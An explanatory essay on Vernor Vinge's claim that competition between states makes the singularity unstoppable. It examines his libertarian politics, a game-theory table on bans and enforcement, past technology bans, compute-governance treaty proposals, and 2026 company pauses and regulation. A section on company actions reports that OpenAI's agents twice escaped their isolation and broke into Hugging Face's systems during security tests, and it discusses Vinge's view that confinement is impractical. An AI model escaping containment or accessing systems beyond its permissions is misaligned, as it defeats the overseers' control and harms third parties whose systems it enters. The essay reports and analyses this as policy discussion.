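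Vinge's friend Mike Gannis objected that human brains carry "millions of years of bloody baggage" and that newly designed machines could be much less destructive. If humans did turn themselves into gods, Gannis said, he would trust only one person to go first, and he patted himself on the chest. Vinge accepted everything except the last part. As a remedy, he proposed giving public research much more encouragement, since nobody could ban secret military research on amplification. He also thought as many people as possible should benefit, because "humanity as a whole is already a greater-than-human source of wisdom".

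These remedies face the same competition that Vinge thought would defeat a ban, and he did not explain why rivals who would pursue a forbidden advance would not also pursue one in secret. A military laboratory can read everything public researchers publish while keeping its own results secret, which gives it an advantage. Openness might still help if the public effort were much larger, or if openness made secret work easier to recognise.

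He was more hopeful about human nature in an interview with Richard Marshall for 3:AM Magazine, where he said that humans have a lot of potential for moral improvement. The interview is undated but probably from late 2011 or later, because Vinge calls *The Children of the Sky* his most recent novel, and that book had not yet come out when Reactor's *A Chat with Vernor Vinge* (2011) appeared in August. He still thought a military arms race might decide whether some kinds of takeoff were hard or soft. But he did not expect the first superhuman minds to wipe out the rest, because living would be cheap and cooperation very profitable.

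### The influence of his politics

The best evidence for a political influence is in these remedies. Vinge preferred public research to secret research and wanted millions of people involved instead of a few officials. Vinge (2007) wrote in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, his notes for a February 2007 talk, that people with hope, information and communication soon start behaving "with wisdom exceeding the elites". Much the same confidence that people can cooperate without being commanded attracted him to anarcho-capitalism. The remedies fit his politics but don't require them, since plenty of people who want a large state also prefer open science to military secrecy.

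The dates show that libertarianism did not give Vinge the idea of superhuman intelligence, but they don't settle whether it led him to doubt that governments could stop it. Vinge told *Reason* that the singularity had informed most of his writing back to his short story "Bookworm, Run!", whose hero is a chimpanzee raised to human intelligence. *Reason* dates the story to 1965, but Vinge's references place it in *Analog* for March 1966. Either way, it came out about fourteen years before he read Friedman.

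It could still have given him the argument about governments, which came much later. He first used the word "singularity" for the idea on a conference panel in 1982. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge describes a January 1983 column in the magazine *Omni* as his first attempt at the subject in print. He wrote there that "we will soon create intelligences greater than our own", as quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry. According to Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, the column already treated the outcome as inevitable, but competition between people was new to the case in 1993. They suggest calling it the "competition explosion", alongside the more familiar intelligence explosion, in which smart machines design smarter ones.

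By 1993 Vinge had been a libertarian for about thirteen years, and he had already combined his politics with the singularity in *Marooned in Realtime*, his first novel to win a Prometheus Award. His politics could therefore have influenced his argument, though the timing does not show that they did.

But the content of the argument suggests that his politics did not lead him there. Its main premise is that people will not give up a large advantage to a rival, which a believer in strong government could easily accept. The argument is even in tension with Friedman's model, in which rival agencies make and keep agreements with no ruler above them. Vinge's argument requires that rival states, which also have no ruler above them, cannot do the same. Both can be true, because Friedman's agencies save money by keeping the peace, while a state that honours a ban on automation gives up an advantage.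 Both men ask what competition rewards instead of what anyone intends, and Friedman's book may well have strengthened that habit in Vinge. But Vinge had doubted that custom could hold back the powerful since "Conquest by Default", long before he read Friedman.

His doubts extended beyond governments. In a Wired interview that Elon University dates to January 1995, he told Kevin Kelly that technology was close to being out of control and that human intervention in general had become "a weaker and weaker constraint" (Kelly, in *Singular Visionary*). Marshall asked him whether superintelligent humans might shut the machines down whenever the machines looked likely to rise. Vinge thought even superintelligent humans would find this very difficult, partly for the same reasons ordinary humans would.

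Vinge also did not think that technology always defeats the state. In the notes for his populism talk, Vinge (2010) described George Orwell's vision of permanent tyranny and Tim May's vision of networks that raise individuals above the state, and guessed that the future would probably match neither. Someone who simply wanted governments to be powerless would easily have chosen May's vision.

Vinge did not include regulation when he listed what might prevent the singularity. He told Reason that the most likely threat to civilisation was nuclear war between states, especially under *mutual assured destruction*, the strategy in which each side deters the other by threatening to annihilate it. He thought it less likely that nobody would ever work out how to write the software, and even less likely that he had badly underestimated the brain. His 2007 talk describes the software failure as an "Age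 of Failed Dreams", in which ever larger projects collapse and demand for better hardware disappears. He later told Marshall that he should have mentioned unrelated disasters such as nuclear war in the 1993 paper. On this view, governments could stop progress mainly by destroying civilisation. In July 2010 he still kept to his forecast window of 2005 to 2030 (Vinge 2010).

Vinge does not seem to have connected his politics to his argument, although he had good opportunities. In 1999 the interviewer for Prometheus asked him about both subjects, for a libertarian readership. Vinge called superhuman intelligence the "one great imponderable" and offered his libertarian scheme as advice for a world in which it never arrives. Neither the speech that McElroy and Vinge printed the next year nor the Prometheus report of his 2014 speech mentions the singularity.

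Marshall came closest to asking Vinge about this directly. He asked why Vinge did not think people should try to stop superhuman intelligence, and offered three possible reasons: stopping it would take repression worse than the thing itself, the good would outweigh the bad, or it would happen whatever anyone did. One would expect a libertarian to choose the first, but Vinge passed over it. He said that, if the technology was possible, he didn't think "any tyranny can stop it", because better computing brings such immense gains in almost everything people do. He added that the singularity would probably be a very good thing for humanity. That hope may have mattered as much as his politics, since it gave him little reason to look for a ban that might work.

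## Has his argument held up?

Vinge died in March 2024, so his view of later events is unknown. His argument depends on what rivals gain by breaking a ban and how easily others can stop them, and both may have changed since 1993.

### When a ban fails

A ban fails in the way Vinge described only if several rivals can make the forbidden advance and any that breaks the ban gains a large advantage over the rest. The work must also be hard to detect, or cheap enough for someone else to repeat after inspectors close the first project.

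A small example shows how these conditions interact. Two states, A and B, each choose whether to hold back or race. The numbers give the value of each outcome to A in arbitrary units, and B's values are the same with the roles reversed.

| Situation | Both hold | A races, B holds | A holds, B races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 6 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| 80% chance of a penalty of 5 for racing alone | 6 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
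| No enforcement, but an even chance of disaster if anyone races | 6 | −6 | −10 | −9 |

Without enforcement, A gains two points by racing, whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 2, although they could have had 6 if neither raced. Vinge's argument is essentially this *prisoner's dilemma*.

If inspectors have an 80 per cent chance of catching a state that races alone, and the penalty is 5 points, the average penalty for racing alone is 4 points. Racing alone is then worth 4, which is less than holding is worth. Any chance of detection above 40 per cent would be enough to make holding better. The penalty doesn't apply if both states race, because neither is left to enforce it. Each state therefore does best by doing what it expects the other to do.

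A bigger prize makes enforcement much harder. If racing alone were worth 100 instead of 8, deterring it with the same inspectors would take a penalty of more than 117, and somebody would have to impose that penalty before the winner became too powerful to punish.

The last row tests Vinge's boldest claim, that progress would continue even if every government were in deadly fear of it. Suppose there are no inspectors, but both states believe that if either one races, there is an even chance of a disaster worth −20 to each. Racing alone is now worth −6, so neither wants to start. But if B is already racing, A gets −10 by holding and −9 by racing, so it races too. In this example, Vinge is right only if each government expects the other to go ahead.

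Vinge once imagined nearly this situation. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on the singularity, and Vinge replied to the thirteen who did (all listed in Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). In his replies, Vinge described two states with military programmes, each convinced that the first to achieve superhuman intelligence would win a final victory. They spy on each other with better and better technology and, in the last hours of the race, take very big chances. He thought that "might be a real extinction event".

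An agreement is more likely to fail when more rivals have to keep it. If each party independently has a 90 per cent chance of complying, the chance that all of them comply is 81 per cent with two parties but only 12 per cent with twenty. Cheap technology is therefore harder to ban, because more parties can afford it and so more must comply.

### The critics of 1998

Hanson's commentators mostly left the argument about governments alone. Their most frequent criticism, as Vinge noted, was of his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. The novelist David Brin came closer to the argument about governments when he listed three possible futures: some form of singularity, self-destruction, and retreat into a more traditional society that discourages risky exploration. Vinge did not reply that competition made such a retreat impossible. Instead, he expected that world to have its ups and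 downs, including fallen civilisations. This seems hard to reconcile with his claim that if the singularity can happen, "it will", though he had warned that the scenarios in his replies were not all consistent with one another.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a young enthusiast for superhuman AI, argued that the singularity was both good and practically inevitable. Vinge wanted to agree, which made him distrust his own reaction. He noticed that pairing a "Good Thing" with an "Inevitable Tide of Time" had driven many of the most persuasive ideologies, whether or not they were true, but added that the pairing is sometimes correct. His warning also applies to his own later answer to Marshall, which made the same two claims.

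Yudkowsky later rejected both halves of this argument. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and they call for an international halt.

### Technologies that states have restrained

In *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022), the AI researcher Katja Grace objects that people often hold back from technologies that look useful, such as biological weapons and human cloning.

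President Richard Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons for attack in 1969, before any treaty required it. The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, bans such weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly ran a huge programme anyway. One side gave up an advance and its rival pursued it, almost exactly as Vinge predicted. Yet the United States did not lose the Cold War as a result. Biological weapons are hard to aim and can infect the side that uses them, and both countries already had nuclear weapons. Grace allows that biological weapons may not be very useful. The case shows that a ban can survive serious cheating if the cheater gains little.

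Cloning is a better example of restraint. Scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, and many countries then banned the cloning of people. No credible report of a cloned person has appeared since. Grace also points to gene editing. After the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies in 2018, a Chinese court sent him to prison. By Vinge's reasoning, one might have expected China to welcome a lead in the technology.

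The reply is that a cloned child takes about twenty years to grow up and gives a country no obvious advantage even then. Better software can pay for itself within months, and each improvement helps fund the next. These examples show that governments can sometimes stop a technology, but they are much weaker evidence against Vinge's narrower claim, which was about automation.

### Chips and an enforceable halt

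Another objection is that advanced AI projects have become easier to detect. Nobody could have policed all the projects that Vinge suggested in 1993, because ordinary computer science departments could carry them out. The most capable AI systems of 2026, by contrast, come from large data centres full of specialised chips. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that this hardware is unusually easy to govern, because large data centres are hard to hide, regulators can count chips and deny them to particular users, and only a few companies can make the most advanced chips.

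Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) turned this into a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid any training run that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Members would have to register and monitor any cluster with more computing power than sixteen H100s, Nvidia chips released in 2022. The treaty would also ban research that made superhuman AI easier to build or the limits harder to verify. These rules are meant to raise the chance of detecting violations enough that neither side needs to trust the other.

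Its authors think the treaty would be sufficient if governments adopted it now, but they concede that the political will does not exist and that new methods could weaken it. The more fundamental problem is new methods. If researchers halved the computing needed for a given result every year, a project that required 10,000 chips today would need about ten in a decade. Inspectors would have to keep lowering the limit and would eventually have to inspect ordinary offices. The treaty therefore restricts research as well as chips, but ideas are much harder to inspect than data centres.

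Vinge's Secure Hardware Environment, which put a regulator inside every chip, was a warning about where such controls might lead. Inspecting a few hundred data centres is far less intrusive, but a ban that had to last for decades could still move in that direction. The effort to block superhuman intelligence might then give governments the means to abuse whatever computing remained.

The gap in computing capacity between the United States and China also affects whether a ban could work. Epoch AI (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate compares two sites, not national totals. If the national gap is at all similar, few parties can compete at the frontier, and the United States could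 slow down for a while without losing its lead. But the same gap might make a halt difficult to negotiate, because China would have to accept permanent second place and the United States would have to stop using its greatest advantage.

### Is the race a choice?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, warn that talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing yet, because it encourages each side to cut corners on safety and to see cooperation as naive. Grace adds that in the usual picture of an arms race, the winner gets something worth having. But if the first superhuman machine would probably destroy its makers, entering the race alone is a mistake whatever the rival does later.

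The example supports them up to a point. With enough enforcement or fear, racing and restraint are both stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what governments expect of each other. A government that believes Vinge will expect its rivals to race and will therefore race too, which makes the belief true. With no enforcement and little fear, however, governments gain by racing whatever anyone believes, so telling people that they have a choice changes nothing.

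By late 2026 some of the companies in the race were making a similar case. In *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) highlighted the remark that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes. But OpenAI also says that a laboratory that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It evidently thinks that the race is foolish and that it can't leave by itself. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to "shift incentives" and help with monitoring and coordination, which amounts to asking for what the second row of the table describes.

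### What companies have done

OpenAI has nevertheless stopped some of its work without waiting for its rivals. During internal security tests in 2026, its models escaped the systems meant to isolate them and broke into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, a model it was preparing, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold.

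OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that its new monitoring used extra computing equal to about 20 per cent of what the monitored work required. Any competitor that skips this safety measure saves money, and Vinge thought this kind of pressure would favour more dangerous models.

A month later the agents escaped again. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security improvements made after the first incident had not been enough. The second pause covered training and evaluation of the most capable models and ended on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

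These pauses count against the strongest reading of Vinge, that nobody gives up an advantage, because OpenAI gave up weeks of work during intense competition. But it paused in order to continue more safely, so the pauses are evidence about whether AI development can be steered and only weak evidence about whether it can be blocked. The escapes support another part of his argument, that confinement is "intrinsically impractical", although he imagined a confined machine persuading people to let it out, and these agents defeated software controls.

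Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, has also slowed down. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on 30 November for a "speed limit". Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and the model's behaviour. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. This is steering too, and the delays are short, but the waiting period applies to machines helping to build better machines, the process Vinge expected to run out of control.

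On the same day, OpenAI went further and asked for a cap. Its *People must remain in control of the future* calls for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each agreed threshold, though *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* points out that the company has not said where the thresholds are or how a developer would pass. In a separate policy statement, OpenAI promises to advocate international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop". If governments enforced such a cap, they would really be trying to block superhuman intelligence, at least for a time. So far the cap is only a proposal, and OpenAI also says it is imperative to keep building smarter AI.

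### What governments have done

American states have begun to regulate the largest developers without limiting what they may build. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). OpenAI has published a document explaining how its practices meet the California law and the European Union's code for general-purpose AI. From January 2027, New York will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to report critical incidents within 72 hours. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois will add annual independent audits from 2028.

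All three laws are attempts at steering. They show that governments can do something about advanced AI, which Vinge never denied. They might also help with a future ban, since officials can learn what developers are doing from audits and incident reports. Their penalties would not deter anyone from racing. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company the law covers.

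Competition between countries has so far had the effect Vinge expected. In September 2026, President Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence". Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reports that the White House was wary of any measure that might cost American firms ground to their Asian rivals. Vinge expected such competition to make bans fail, but here it prevented a ban from being tried. His claim was also about a world in which all governments were in deadly fear of superhuman intelligence, and the American government plainly wasn't.

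Hours after Trump spoke, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the same assembly that he wanted a single set of global standards. On 30 November he proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, sets out four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check the developers' work, and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

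The compact would steer development. It contains no ban and, as yet, no penalties, although any enforceable limit would need independent checks. Burnham's central principle is that humans must always keep control of AI, and he wants elected governments to shape its future. His approach addresses the danger of machines escaping human control better than it addresses Vinge's fear that governments would pervert superhuman intelligence, because a government that used obedient machines against its own citizens would still be keeping humans in control.
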